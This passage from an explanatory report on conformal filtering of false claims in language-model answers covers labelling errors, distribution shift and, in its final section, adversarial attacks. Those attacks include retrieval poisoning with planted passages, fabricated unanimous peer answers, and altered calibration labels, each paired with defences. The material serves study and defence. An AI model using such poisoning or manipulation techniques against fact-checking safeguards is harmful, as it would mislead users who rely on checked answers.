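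An outdated reference can make a filter either stricter or more lenient. On 17–24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the dataset, GPT-4o mini gave the current answer but was marked wrong because the reference was outdated, and such labels make a filter stricter. The filter becomes more lenient when an outdated answer is labelled true because it matches an outdated reference. BoolQ supplies a passage with each question, and giving Qwen2.5 7B the passage made it agree more often with the old reference answers than with the current facts. If the model, the claim score and the labeller all depend on the same old passage, an outdated claim can get both a high score and a label of "true".

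### How labelling errors add up

Suppose a filter keeps at most m claims per answer, and each kept claim has a probability of at most ε of being false although the labeller would mark it as true. A false claim can then reach the reader in two ways:

1. The labeller would have marked the claim as false, but the filter kept it. Conformal calibration limits the probability that an answer contains such a claim to α.
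2. The labeller would have marked the claim as true. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the probability that an answer contains such a claim is at most mε.

Adding the two gives

P(response-level error) ≤ α + mε.

With α = 0.1, m = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.1 + 10 × 0.01 = 20%, twice the target. The judge need not be very poor for ε to reach 1%, which happens if 3% of the kept claims are false and the judge misses a third of them. The same ε gives a bound of 66% for an answer of 56 claims, the average for Opus 5.5 on the financial questions. Keeping the bound at 20% for an answer of that length would require an ε below 0.18%.

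The bound holds even if the labelling errors depend on one another. When they cluster in the same answers, the actual error rate is lower than the bound. But ε has to be the judge's error rate on the high-scoring claims that the filter keeps, and this may differ from the judge's average over all claims.

A developer who knows ε can calibrate to a stricter target of α − mε. With ten claims and an ε of 0.5%, an overall limit of 10% requires a target of 5%. If ε is 1%, labelling errors alone account for the full 10%.

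The bound has no term for true claims that the labeller marks as false. These errors raise the threshold and so remove more text, as in the Jupiter example, but they do not add false statements to the output.

### Random errors make a filter stricter

In two experiments, researchers deliberately corrupted calibration labels. Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026), in *IntroConformal*, filtered claims in LLaVA-1.5's image descriptions to limit the average share of kept claims that were false. They flipped some calibration labels at random, recalibrated, and measured errors with the original test labels.

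Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, had language models choose the better of two answers and abstain when unsure. They aimed for at most 10% of the choices made to differ from human preferences. The last two columns show their results for Qwen2.5 14B on MT-Bench, a set of conversations:

| Labels flipped | Image descriptions: average false share | Image descriptions: answers emptied | Choices: error rate | Choices: share made |
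|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.4% | 25% | 9.8% | 51% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 54% | 5.3% | 47% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 68% | 0.3% | 14% |
| 15% | Below 0.1% | 77% | 0% | 0% |

Errors fell as the labels got worse, because most random flips turn a correct item into an apparent mistake. If a system's true error rate is p and a fraction η of the labels flip, the apparent error rate is

p(1−η) + (1−p)η.

If the true error rate p is 5% and the share of flipped labels η is 10%, the measured error rate is 4.5% + 9.5% = 14%, so the calibration procedure chooses a stricter threshold than it needs. When 15% of the labels flip, even a perfect system appears to be wrong 15% of the time. No threshold can then be expected to meet a 10% target, which explains why the model in the table stopped making choices.

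Strict claim filtering would be even more sensitive to label errors. If an answer contains 20 true claims and 5% of labels flip at random, the probability that at least one true claim is labeled false is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Most calibration scores would be too high, so the filter would delete far more claims than necessary.

*Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) finds that noisy labels usually make conformal prediction more cautious, though adversarial noise can be an exception. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) shows that coverage can land above or below the target, depending on the noise.

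### Judges that share the model's mistakes

A language model judge probably makes systematic mistakes. If it was trained on data similar to that of the model that wrote the answers, it may accept the same falsehoods. These errors all count false claims as true, so they make the error rate look lower than it is. If 15% of a system's outputs are wrong and the judge misses a third of the errors, the system appears to be wrong 10% of the time and meets a 10% target.

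These errors also tend to affect the claims that matter most for the threshold. A misconception that the model repeats in every sample gets a high claim score, so it often determines the answer's calibration score. Suppose the astronomy website switches to a judge that marks two such claims as true, the one about Pluto that scored 0.89 and the one about Uranus that scored 0.77. The calibration scores of the answers containing them fall to 0.30 and 0.49, and the threshold drops from 0.77 to 0.62. The false claim that Titan is the largest moon in the Solar System, which scored 0.64, now stays in its answer. If the judge accepts that claim too, a test using the judge's labels will not detect the error.

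Models share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors. Using one model's answers to grade the others overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the grading model.

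A judge that reads reference passages should share fewer errors with the model that wrote the claims than a judge that answers from memory, but it can still misread the passages. In Rahali and colleagues' biography experiment, GPT-4o both wrote the final answers and labelled their claims against Wikipedia. Atabuzzaman and colleagues acknowledge that systematic bias in the labels could make the threshold too lenient. Their experiment with randomly flipped labels does not test for this. The test labels they treated as true also came from GPT-4o, although earlier researchers had checked those labels against human ratings.

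Adding more judges helps less when their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language model judges. By the usual formula for averaging correlated measurements, the ten provide as much information as about 3.5 independent judges (10/(1 + 9 × 0.21)). *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors were also correlated between language models and a cheaper, faster type of judge, even with each vendor's more capable model.

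### Correcting a judge with human labels

A small sample with human labels can reveal how often a judge is wrong, including mistakes that it shares with the model. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use such a sample to test whether a system's failure rate is below a limit α. They estimate the judge's detection rate d, the share of faulty answers that it flags, and its false-alarm rate f, the share of sound answers that it flags. If the true failure rate is exactly α, the judge should flag a share

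α′ = f + (d−f)α

of all answers. The developer then has the judge label a much larger sample and compares the share it flags with α′.

If a judge makes the same errors on whole answers as GPT-5.1 made on the 200 claims, then d = 19/28, or 68%, and f = 21/172, or 12%. For a 10% limit, α′ is about 17.8%. A raw flag rate of 15% would appear to exceed the 10% limit, but it corresponds to a true failure rate of about 5%.

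The estimates of d and f are themselves uncertain, so Feng and colleagues require the flag rate to fall below a stricter value:

c = α′ − z√[α′(1−α′)/N + α²d(1−d)/n₁ + (1−α)²f(1−f)/n₀].

N is the number of answers that only the judge labels, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of faulty and sound answers in the human sample. With z set to 1.645, a system that should fail has at most about a 5% chance of passing. With N = 10,000, n₁ = 28 and n₀ = 172, c is 13.8%, and a system would need an estimated true failure rate below about 2.8% to pass a 10% limit. Most of this safety margin comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate, so collecting more judge labels would barely reduce the margin.

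By Feng and colleagues' criterion, if the true failure rate is 5%, a developer would be more likely to certify the system using the 200 human labels alone than by adding a judge this unreliable. A judge that flagged 90% of faulty answers and 1% of sound ones would be worth using. In their experiments on toxic comments and unsafe responses, the correction controlled the rate of wrongful passes, and its advantage over human labels alone also depended on the judge's quality.

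The correction tests a filter whose threshold has already been chosen. A developer could calibrate with the judge's labels, freeze the filter, and then test its output on new questions. A developer who tried several thresholds on the same data would need the allowance for multiple tests described earlier. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) corrects the conformal threshold itself, but for classifiers with a known noise level. It also assumes that, given the true label, errors do not depend on the input. A judge that repeatedly accepts particular misconceptions violates that assumption.

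Feng and colleagues' method can handle such a judge if the human sample includes these misconceptions as often as the larger sample does. Both samples must be i.i.d. draws from the same source, so a developer should estimate d and f on filtered answers, where the filter has already removed the easy errors. Choosing the judge requires separate data, because picking the judge that looks best on the human sample would make its error rates look too low. The formula also relies on a normal approximation that can fail when the sample contains fewer than about five faulty answers. If 5% of filtered answers are faulty, a sample of 100 human-labelled answers would contain about five.

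Human labels can also help combine several judges. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) shows that a judge that is right 30% of the time on two-way choices is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because reversing its votes makes it right 70% of the time. This theory assumes that the judges' errors are independent once the correct answer is known, which the correlations above contradict. In tests with real judges on four datasets, the full panel still generally gave better probability estimates than the three or five most accurate judges alone.

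These corrections all assume the human labels are correct. If the annotators share a misconception with the judge, the estimated detection rate will be too high and the test too lenient. Checking the annotators with hidden claims with known answers, as in the *DeepFact* study, can expose some of these errors before anyone uses the labels to correct a judge.

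## What happens when real questions differ from the calibration data?

The ranking argument requires a new answer's calibration score to be exchangeable with the old ones. This score depends on the question, the model's answer, the labels that its claims would receive, and the scores that the software gives them. Any of these can change after a developer sets the threshold:

- **The questions.** Users may start asking about different subjects. If a given question and answer would still receive the same labels, this is *covariate shift*. It breaks the assumption that old and new questions come from the same source.
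- **The facts.** An answer that gave Saturn 146 moons was correct in 2024 but wrong from March 2025, when the official count rose to 274. The question, the answer and the claim scores can all stay the same while the correct label changes. This breaks the assumption that labels depend only on the case, which most corrections for covariate shift also need.
- **The generating model.** A new model gives different answers to the same questions, so its mistakes and their scores can differ from those in the calibration set. This breaks the requirement to use one model throughout.
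- **The scoring model or its settings.** The questions, answers and labels stay the same, but the claims get different scores. This is *score shift*, and it breaks the requirement to use one scoring rule throughout.

People can also change the inputs deliberately to defeat a filter, which the next section covers.

### When the mix of questions changes

In the earlier biography example, error rates of 5% for famous people and 30% for obscure people averaged 10%, because 80% of the questions were about famous people. If that share falls to 40%, the average becomes

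0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 2% + 18% = 20%.

The overall error rate doubles, although the filter has not changed and neither group gets worse answers. Setting a separate threshold for each group, with a 10% error target, would have prevented this, because any mix of two groups with 10% error rates also has a 10% error rate. But separate thresholds protect only against changes in the mix of groups that the developer thought to separate.

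A general bound covers all four kinds of change. Let P be the distribution of calibration cases and Q the distribution of new ones, where a case includes the question, the answer, the labels and the claim scores. The *total variation distance*, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. If the calibration cases are independent draws from P and the new case is an independent draw from Q, then

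coverage ≥ 1 − α − TV(P, Q).

For a fixed threshold, "the filtered answer contains no false claims" is a single event, so its probability under Q is at most TV(P, Q) lower than under P. Averaging over calibration sets gives the bound.

In the biography example, the share of questions about obscure people rises from 20% to 60%, so the distance is 0.4 and the bound guarantees only 50% coverage. The bound is this low because it covers the worst case, in which the filter is always right about one group and always wrong about the other. Here the groups' error rates differ by 25 percentage points, so coverage falls by 0.4 × 25 = 10 points, to 80%.

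A developer usually can't calculate the distance, because it depends on the labels of the new answers. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a more detailed bound in which each calibration case contributes to the possible loss in proportion to its weight. Giving less weight to calibration cases that don't resemble the new ones can therefore reduce the loss.

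### Reweighting the calibration answers

*Weighted conformal prediction*, which Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues proposed in 2019, corrects for covariate shift. It uses the *density ratio* r(x), which is how common a case x is now divided by how common it was during calibration. Calibration case i gets the weight

wᵢ = r(xᵢ) / (r(x₁) + … + r(xₙ) + r(xₙ₊₁)),

where xₙ₊₁ is the new case. The threshold is the lowest value t for which the calibration scores at or below t have a total weight of at least 1−α. The new case's own weight counts as if its score were infinite. If nothing has changed, every ratio is 1, every weight is 1/(n+1), and the method gives the ordinary threshold.

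Suppose the biography service calibrated on 40 answers about famous people and 10 about obscure people. After the change in the mix, the ratio is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for famous people and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for obscure people. The five highest calibration scores (invented here) are:

| Calibration score | Subject | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Obscure | 3 |
| 0.95 | Obscure | 3 |
| 0.93 | Famous | 0.5 |
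| 0.90 | Obscure | 3 |
| 0.86 | Famous | 0.5 |

With equal weights and a 10% target, the threshold is the fifth-highest score, 0.86. If a user asks about an obscure person, the ratios add up to 40 × 0.5 + 10 × 3 + 3 = 53, and at most a tenth of this, 5.3, may lie above the threshold. The new case takes up 3, and the remaining 2.3 is too little for even one obscure calibration answer, so the threshold rises to 0.97. If a user asks about a famous person, the total is 50.5 and the allowance is 5.05. The new case takes up 0.5, which leaves room for one obscure answer but not two, so the threshold is 0.95.

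If the ratios are correct and the labels for a given case have not changed, coverage under the new mix is at least 90%. However, the filter deletes more claims, and the threshold effectively depends on fewer answers. Lin and colleagues measure the second effect with the *effective sample size*, the square of the sum of the calibration ratios divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 50²/(40 × 0.5² + 10 × 3²) = 25, so the 50 labelled answers are about as informative as 25 unweighted ones.

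Reweighting cannot supply information about questions that were absent from calibration. If users ask about a subject that the calibration source never produced, the ratio is infinite, so the new case gets all the weight and the filter deletes the whole answer.

### Estimating the weights without labels

In practice, a developer has to estimate the ratios from the new questions. Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining*, do this by sorting questions into known subject areas and correcting for sorting mistakes. Suppose that on the calibration questions, the sorting software puts 90% of obscure people and 20% of famous people in the "obscure" group. If it puts 620 of 1,000 new questions in that group, the number m that are really about obscure people satisfies

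0.9m + 0.2(1,000 − m) = 620,

so m = 600. The new share is 60%, and the developer has found it without checking any answers. This works only if questions within each group are still like the old ones.

Lin and colleagues' domain-shift-aware conformal prediction doesn't need named groups. It embeds a batch of unlabelled prompts from the new setting along with the calibration prompts, then trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the sets are the same size, a calibration prompt that the classifier gives a 75% probability of being new gets a ratio of 0.75/0.25 = 3.

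Such estimates can be extreme, and one unusual question could get a ratio so large that the threshold becomes infinite. Lin and colleagues therefore replace the new case's ratio with the largest ratio in the calibration set. In the biography example this is 3, so every question gets the same threshold, 0.97. This keeps the threshold stable, but coverage can fall below the target by up to the amount in their bound.

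The weighted method was tested on multiple-choice questions in 17 subjects with 16 open-weight models, calibrating on one subject and testing on another. Each output was a set of answer options, and the target was for 90% of the sets to include the right one. For every model, ordinary conformal prediction fell well short of 90% on some pairs of subjects, and for several models it fell short on more than half of the pairs. The weighted method raised median coverage for every model and made the sets modestly larger. In a claim filter, the equivalent of a larger set is a higher threshold, which deletes more text.

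### Questions that keep changing

A batch method is less suitable when questions arrive one at a time and their mix keeps changing. *CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a claim filter for this situation. The filter updates its estimate of the density ratio after every question and uses the new estimate in the weighted formula.

CoFact runs several estimators in parallel. One restarts after every question, another after every two, and others after every four, eight and so on. Restarting more often lets an estimator react faster to a change but leaves it less data to use. CoFact combines the estimators, giving more weight to those that have better distinguished the new cases from the calibration cases. This process doesn't require labels for the new answers.

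The method assumes that a given prompt and response would always receive the same labels, so it cannot correct for changes in the facts. It also assumes that the ratio of each case's frequency in real use to its frequency during calibration has a fixed upper limit and fits the type of formula that the estimators use.

Hu and colleagues guarantee an average over time. Over T questions, the gap between the observed error rate and α has a bound that depends on T, on the number of calibration answers n, and on V, the total amount by which the question distribution has changed. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their proof supports a bound of

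max((V/T)^(1/3), T^(−1/2)) + n^(−1/2).

Their theorem states the bound with V/T raised to the power 2/3, a faster rate than the proof supports. With either exponent, the bound approaches zero only if the changes become small relative to the number of questions. If the mix keeps changing at a constant rate, V/T stays the same however long the system runs. An average over time can also meet the target despite a bad month, if other months are better than the target.

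Hu and colleagues tested CoFact on medical questions (MedLFQA) and biographies (WikiData) by changing how often they drew each kind of question. The medical questions gradually shifted towards those with long answers, and the biographies towards people whose Wikipedia pages get few views. These are the results for a gradual change over 2,000 questions with a 90% target:

| Dataset | Method | Answers without false claims | Claims kept |
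|---|---|---|---|
| MedLFQA | Single threshold | 81.1% | 91.2% |
| MedLFQA | Cherian and colleagues | 94.0% | 38.9% |
| MedLFQA | CoFact | 89.5% | 71.5% |
| WikiData | Single threshold | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| WikiData | Cherian and colleagues | 72.4% | 91.0% |
| WikiData | CoFact | 89.6% | 74.8% |

On the medical questions, CoFact removed most of the shortfall but kept 20 percentage points fewer claims than the single threshold. With about 240 calibration answers, a tenth of the usual number, it kept 61% of claims. On the biographies, the single threshold was already close to the target, so CoFact had little to correct. The retention figures in the table are much higher than those Noh and colleagues found for a single threshold, so they are mainly useful for comparing the table's methods with each other.

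CoFact's advantage may not come only from tracking changes over time. Hu and colleagues also tested a medical shift that stayed constant, and CoFact still reached 90.4%, compared with 85.9% for a fixed estimator trained on all the test prompts. The researchers created the shifts by resampling labelled answers, so the assumption of unchanged labels held automatically.

A third test, WildChat+, used 1,450 prompts from real users' conversations with ChatGPT, in the order they arrived. The earlier half was for calibration and the later half for testing. Both the single threshold and the method from Cherian and colleagues were below the 90% target most of the time. CoFact also fell short for roughly the first 50 steps, while it had little new data, but came close to the target after about 150. Hu and colleagues give these results only as charts, without figures for how many claims the filter kept.

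### Calibrating on one model and using another

A developer who switches models might keep the old threshold to avoid the expense of new labels. Chen and colleagues tested this by calibrating on GPT-4 answers that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled, then filtering answers from Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and SmolLM2 360M. For comparison, they also calibrated on 50 answers from the model under test.

With the GPT-4 answers, factuality often fell below the target, especially when the target was strict. With Qwen3 4B, the drop was largest on mathematics. Filtering with some entailment scores still met the targets for Qwen3 4B, but it did so by deleting many true claims. The same scores did worse with Llama 3.2 3B, so a scoring method that still works after one change of model may fail after another.

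Switching models may not explain the whole drop. People labelled the GPT-4 answers, while GPT-5 nano labelled the new ones, so the standard for counting a claim as factual may also have changed. Chen and colleagues recommend collecting calibration data with the generator and scorer that users will get.

In principle, a developer could treat the change to a new model as covariate shift and reweight the old model's answers. But if the new model makes mistakes that the old one almost never made, the calibration set has few or no relevant answers to reweight.

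### Changing the settings of the same model

A change in settings can invalidate a threshold even when the model and questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) examined two settings that operators often adjust. Quantization stores the model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Temperature controls how strongly the model favours its most likely outputs.

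Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the threshold from calibration is 25%. The prediction set includes every option at or above the threshold, so it contains the first two. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to 78%, 20% and 2%, so the set now contains only the first. The ranking of the options has not changed, but the set now misses the correct answer if that is the second option.

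Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight small models with three levels of precision and four temperatures, or 12 combinations. They studied multiple-choice and classification tasks, not claim filtering. These are the average coverage rates with a 90% target when the deployed model used 4-bit weights and a temperature of 0.5:

| Dataset | Calibrated with the same settings | Average over other settings | Worst other setting |
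|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On a fourth dataset, coverage was usually within a few points of the target. The drop to 64% on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, occurred at a low temperature, where mismatches reduced coverage the most. Coverage under mismatch on MMLU-Pro averaged 84.2% across all four deployment temperatures. These averages combine changes in temperature and precision, so they don't show how much each contributed. Some mismatches raised coverage.

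A filter that scores claims by how often they recur across sampled answers could fail in a similar way. At a lower temperature, the answers tend to be more alike, so false claims may recur more often. Their scores would then rise while the threshold stayed the same, and more of them would pass the filter.

If the settings may vary, a developer can calculate a threshold for each combination of settings and always use the highest. Doula and Mühlhäuser prove that this meets the target under every combination included in calibration. In nearly all their tests it restored coverage, though it also made the sets larger. Mixing calibration data from all 12 combinations was much less effective, with 68.6% coverage on MMLU-Pro.

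### Adjusting the threshold after mistakes

*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, responds to mistakes instead of estimating what has changed. Their version adjusts the target error rate after each prediction. A simpler version adjusts the threshold directly:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + γ(errₜ − α).

Here λₜ is the threshold for answer t, errₜ is 1 if the filtered answer contains a false claim and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, an error raises the threshold by 0.009 and a correct answer lowers it by 0.001, so it takes nine correct answers to reverse the increase from one error.

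Adding up the changes over T answers gives

average error rate = α + (λ_T₊₁ − λ₁)/(γT).

If claim scores run from 0 to 1, the threshold cannot rise much above 1, because above 1 the filter deletes every claim and makes no more errors. After T answers, the average error rate can therefore exceed the target by at most about 1/(γT). With γ = 0.01, this is ten percentage points after 1,000 answers and one point after 10,000. This bound holds whatever causes the errors, so it covers changes in the facts and the models as well as the questions. But it does not show which users get the errors, or when.

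The method requires feedback on whether each answer was correct. For a claim filter, someone would have to check every filtered answer soon after the software produced it, and a service that could do this might not need a filter. User complaints are a poor substitute because users often can't recognise a false claim.

The results of adaptive conformal inference also depend on its step size. Hu and colleagues gave the method the true labels for their medical questions. With a step size of 0.001, 90.9% of answers had no false claims and the filter kept 64% of the claims. With 0.005, the value that Gibbs and Candès recommend, 97.5% of answers had no false claims, but the filter kept only 21% of the claims. CoFact kept 72% of the claims and came close to the 90% target without using labels for new answers.

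Kotte tested the method for declining to answer with a fixed threshold and an adaptive one. The adaptive threshold worked well when the data changed gradually. In 25 tests on data in its original order, it missed its target only once, while the fixed threshold missed 15 times. Both did badly when Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, such as TriviaQA and then Natural Questions. With a 10% limit on errors among the answers given, the fixed threshold missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers, and so did the adaptive threshold at all seven step sizes.

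These transfers were very hard because the models were wrong on 40–84% of the new questions. By the formula for minimum abstention, even a system with a perfect confidence score would have had to decline 33–82% of them. The few runs that met the target declined almost every question. Adaptive conformal inference controls a different quantity, the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, but at a step size of 0.01 it exceeded a 10% limit on that share in 11 of 16 transfers. Kotte's printed formula lowers the threshold for answering after an error, when it should raise it. If the experiments used that formula, they may understate what adaptation can achieve.

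A separate monitoring method met the target in all 16 transfers by declining to answer whenever it could not certify the error rate. When the target was achievable, it answered 65–97% of questions. But it must be given the correct result even for questions it declines. Kotte proves that without this information, no method that ever answers can guarantee its error rate under every possible change, because it can't detect when answering has become safe.

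### Which changes show up without labels?

Unlabelled data can reveal some changes, and the remedy depends on which part of the system has changed:

| What changed | How to detect it without labels | What the threshold needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of questions | Train a classifier to tell old questions from new ones | New weights, or new labelled answers if the calibration set has too few similar ones |
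| Facts | Not possible from questions, answers and scores alone | New labels for the affected claims |
| Generating model | Ask a fixed set of questions regularly and compare the answers | New answers with new labels |
| Scoring model or settings | Score a fixed set of saved claims regularly and compare the results | New scores for the saved calibration claims, with the old labels |

A change of scorer takes the least work to fix, because the developer can keep all the human labels. Changes in the facts are the hardest to notice, because a claim that has become false looks exactly as it did when it was true. The developer can, however, watch for updates to the reference.

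These checks can show that something has changed, but not whether the error rate is still acceptable. A classifier may easily distinguish new questions from the calibration questions even when the filter handles the new ones well. The error rate may also rise while the overall distribution of claim scores barely changes, for example if a new model's output repeats a misconception with high confidence.

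Measuring the error rate requires fewer new labels than a full recalibration. For example, a developer with a 10% target could check 100 randomly chosen filtered answers each month and recalibrate if 16 or more contained a false claim. If the true error rate were still 10%, this check would raise a false alarm about 4% of the time. If the rate had risen to 20%, as in the biography example, the check would detect the increase about 87% of the time. Empty answers in the sample would not need labels.

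## Does the guarantee hold against an adversary?

The guarantee limits how often a filter fails on questions drawn from the same distribution as the calibration questions, but an adversary can choose questions from a different one. Suppose a filter has a 10% response-level error rate, and all its failures come from one tenth of the questions. Someone who asks only those questions gets a false claim every time, even though the filter meets its target on the usual mix. This is the worst case that the total variation bound allows.

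Separate thresholds for each group of questions help only partly, because an adversary can pick the hardest questions within a group. A guarantee for every individual question would solve the problem, but no useful filter can offer one without further assumptions.

People who seek out false answers may harm nobody else unless they publish those answers as the output of a checked service. An adversary can harm other users more directly by influencing retrieved text or other material in the model's context. This can change the answer and its claim scores even though the user's question stays the same. An adversary who influences the calibration labels can change the threshold used to filter every later answer.

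### False claims that look true

Chen and colleagues tested how well filters handle false claims that are hard to spot. They replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with *distractors*, which are false claims that GPT-5 nano made up and judged to be mistakes it could plausibly have made. The calibration answers contained no distractors, so they were no longer exchangeable with the test answers.

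The researchers replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in biographies, mathematics solutions and answers to Natural Questions with distractors. With all three scoring models, factuality fell sharply as the share of distractors rose. On mathematics it fell quickly even at 10%, probably because changing one number can make a step false without making it look odd. Stricter targets raised factuality again, but the filter then deleted many more true claims.

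A 10% replacement rate is severe for a long answer. If each of 20 true claims has a 10% chance of being replaced with a distractor, 88% of answers (1 − 0.9²⁰) will contain at least one distractor. A filter that deleted 19 out of every 20 distractors would still leave at least one in about 10% of answers, in addition to the errors it already allowed.

Chen and colleagues then put distractors in the calibration answers too, and kept the rate in the test answers at 25%. Factuality stayed well below the target when the calibration rate was 10%. It reached the target when the calibration rate was also 25%, but far more answers were empty, especially in mathematics. The scores could not reliably separate distractors from true claims, so a threshold high enough to remove the distractors also removed much of the correct text. A developer would also need to know roughly how many distractors to expect.

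### Misleading sources

Chen and colleagues gave every model a reference with the right information, so their test does not cover misleading sources. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (2026) measured what happens when someone plants false passages among those a question-answering system retrieves. Without a defence, the system gave the planted answer to 54.7% of questions. A defence that detects coordinated passages by their similarity to one another reduced this to 16.2%.

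The system could give the planted answer even when planted passages did not outnumber the others. In the main test, planted passages were a majority of those retrieved for 53% of questions. This fell to 20% when they had to compete with ordinary passages in a search index, but the system still gave the planted answer on 51% of the questions where planted passages appeared.

Defences can also remove good evidence. On Natural Questions, the similarity defence allowed slightly fewer planted answers than a rival method (16.7% against 18.2%), but its accuracy was lower when nothing had been planted (19.2% against 22.2%).

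These experiments did not use claim filters. However, a filter that scores claims by their support in the retrieved text would probably give a planted claim a high score. If the retrieved passages are also the reference, the planted claim is labelled factual and does not count against the target. An automated labeller that searches for its own evidence is not necessarily safer. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026) warns that planted evidence can also mislead fact-checkers, and proposes screening passages by meaning and wording after retrieval.

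### Wrong answers from other models

Some systems show a model the answers of other models before it answers. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, tested how this affects prediction sets for multiple-choice questions. They calibrated four open-weight models answering alone, with a 90% coverage target. Then they gave the models fabricated peer answers that all chose the same wrong option. Coverage fell from 90.0% to 73.9%. In a wider test with six models and seven types of task, it fell to 69.8%.

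The wrong answers had this effect only when they were unanimous. Coverage rose to between 93% and 95% when the peers disagreed or were all correct. With a separate threshold for each model, coverage under unanimous wrong answers ranged from 61% for Qwen2.5 7B to 90% for Gemma 2 9B. Neither size nor confidence protected the models. Coverage for Qwen2.5 32B was only 63%. Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma gave the correct option almost the same average probability when they answered alone, but the wrong peers lowered it by 0.75 for Qwen2.5 7B and only 0.15 for Gemma.

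This is a score shift, which reweighting the questions cannot correct. Suppose a model is asked which moon is the largest in the Solar System, and the prediction set includes every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 30%. On its own, the model gives Ganymede 60% and Titan 35%, so the set contains both. After reading that its peers all chose Titan, the model gives Ganymede 20% and Titan 75%, so the set contains only the wrong answer. The distribution of questions has not changed, so every density ratio is 1 and weighted conformal prediction does not change the threshold.

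A developer could instead treat the peers' messages as part of the case, which would make the change a covariate shift. But if the calibration data contain no such messages, the density ratio is infinite. Hu and Su add that an adversary can change the messages after seeing the developer's estimate, so there is no fixed distribution to estimate.

Calibrating on answers that the models gave after seeing peers' wrong answers restored coverage to 90.0%. The average prediction set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options for a predictor that averaged the four models' probabilities. As with the distractors, the developer has to anticipate the attack and accept less informative output.

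In a claim filter, a false claim in the context could likewise get a high score if the model repeated it in most of its sampled answers.

### Altered calibration labels

Random labelling errors usually make a filter stricter, but an adversary can choose errors that make it more lenient. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, measured the effect on image classification with a 90% coverage target. Altering one calibration label reduced coverage from 89.7% to 87.2%, and altering two reduced it to 85.9%. These drops are surprisingly large, because the ranking argument implies that altering one score should lower coverage by less than one percentage point on average with the 100–150 calibration images they describe.

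Their defence assumes a maximum number of altered labels and uses the most cautious threshold consistent with that maximum. It restored coverage to 90%. On clean data, it increased the average set size from 1.41 labels to 1.58 when the assumed maximum was one altered label and to 1.62 when it was two.

A similar defence for a claim filter can be built from the ranking argument alone. Suppose an adversary can alter the labels in at most r calibration answers. Marking false claims as true lowers those answers' calibration scores, which can move the threshold down by at most r places in the original ranking. Using the (k+r)-th smallest score instead of the k-th gives a threshold at least as high as the correct labels would have given. For the astronomy website, allowing for one altered answer would raise the threshold from the eighth score, 0.77, to the ninth, 0.89. With only nine calibration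 answers, allowing for two would mean deleting every claim.

Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, also allow for an adversary who adds or removes calibration cases. They divide the calibration data into separate parts, calculate a prediction set from each, and keep only the labels that enough of the sets include. One altered case can affect only one part's prediction set, or two if the change moves it to another part. But each part needs enough data of its own, so with a 10% target, five parts need at least 45 labelled cases in total.

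### Robust conformal prediction

*Robust conformal prediction* extends the guarantee to altered inputs by limiting how much an adversary can change them. The developer first defines B(x), the set of allowed versions of an input x. For an image, B(x) might contain every version in which the total change to the pixels is below some limit. The requirement is then

P(the prediction set for x̃ contains the correct label) ≥ 1−α,

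whichever version x̃ in B(x) the adversary chooses.

The usual way to meet this requirement is to use a *worst-case score*. Applied to a claim filter, the method would have three steps:

1. Set the threshold q on unaltered calibration answers.
2. For each claim in a new answer, calculate a lower limit on the score it could have had before any allowed change.
3. Keep the claim only if this lower limit is above q.

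If the ordinary filter would have deleted a false claim without the attack, the claim's original score was at or below q. The lower limit cannot be higher than the original score, so the robust filter also deletes the claim. Coverage is therefore still at least 1−α, provided the attack changes only the scores and not the claims.

Suppose the allowed changes can move any score by at most 0.1. The astronomy website's threshold then effectively rises from 0.77 to 0.87, so the filter removes the Titan answer's true claim that Huygens discovered the moon, which scored 0.86. The guarantee is still an average over questions, so an adversary can choose questions on which the filter fails.

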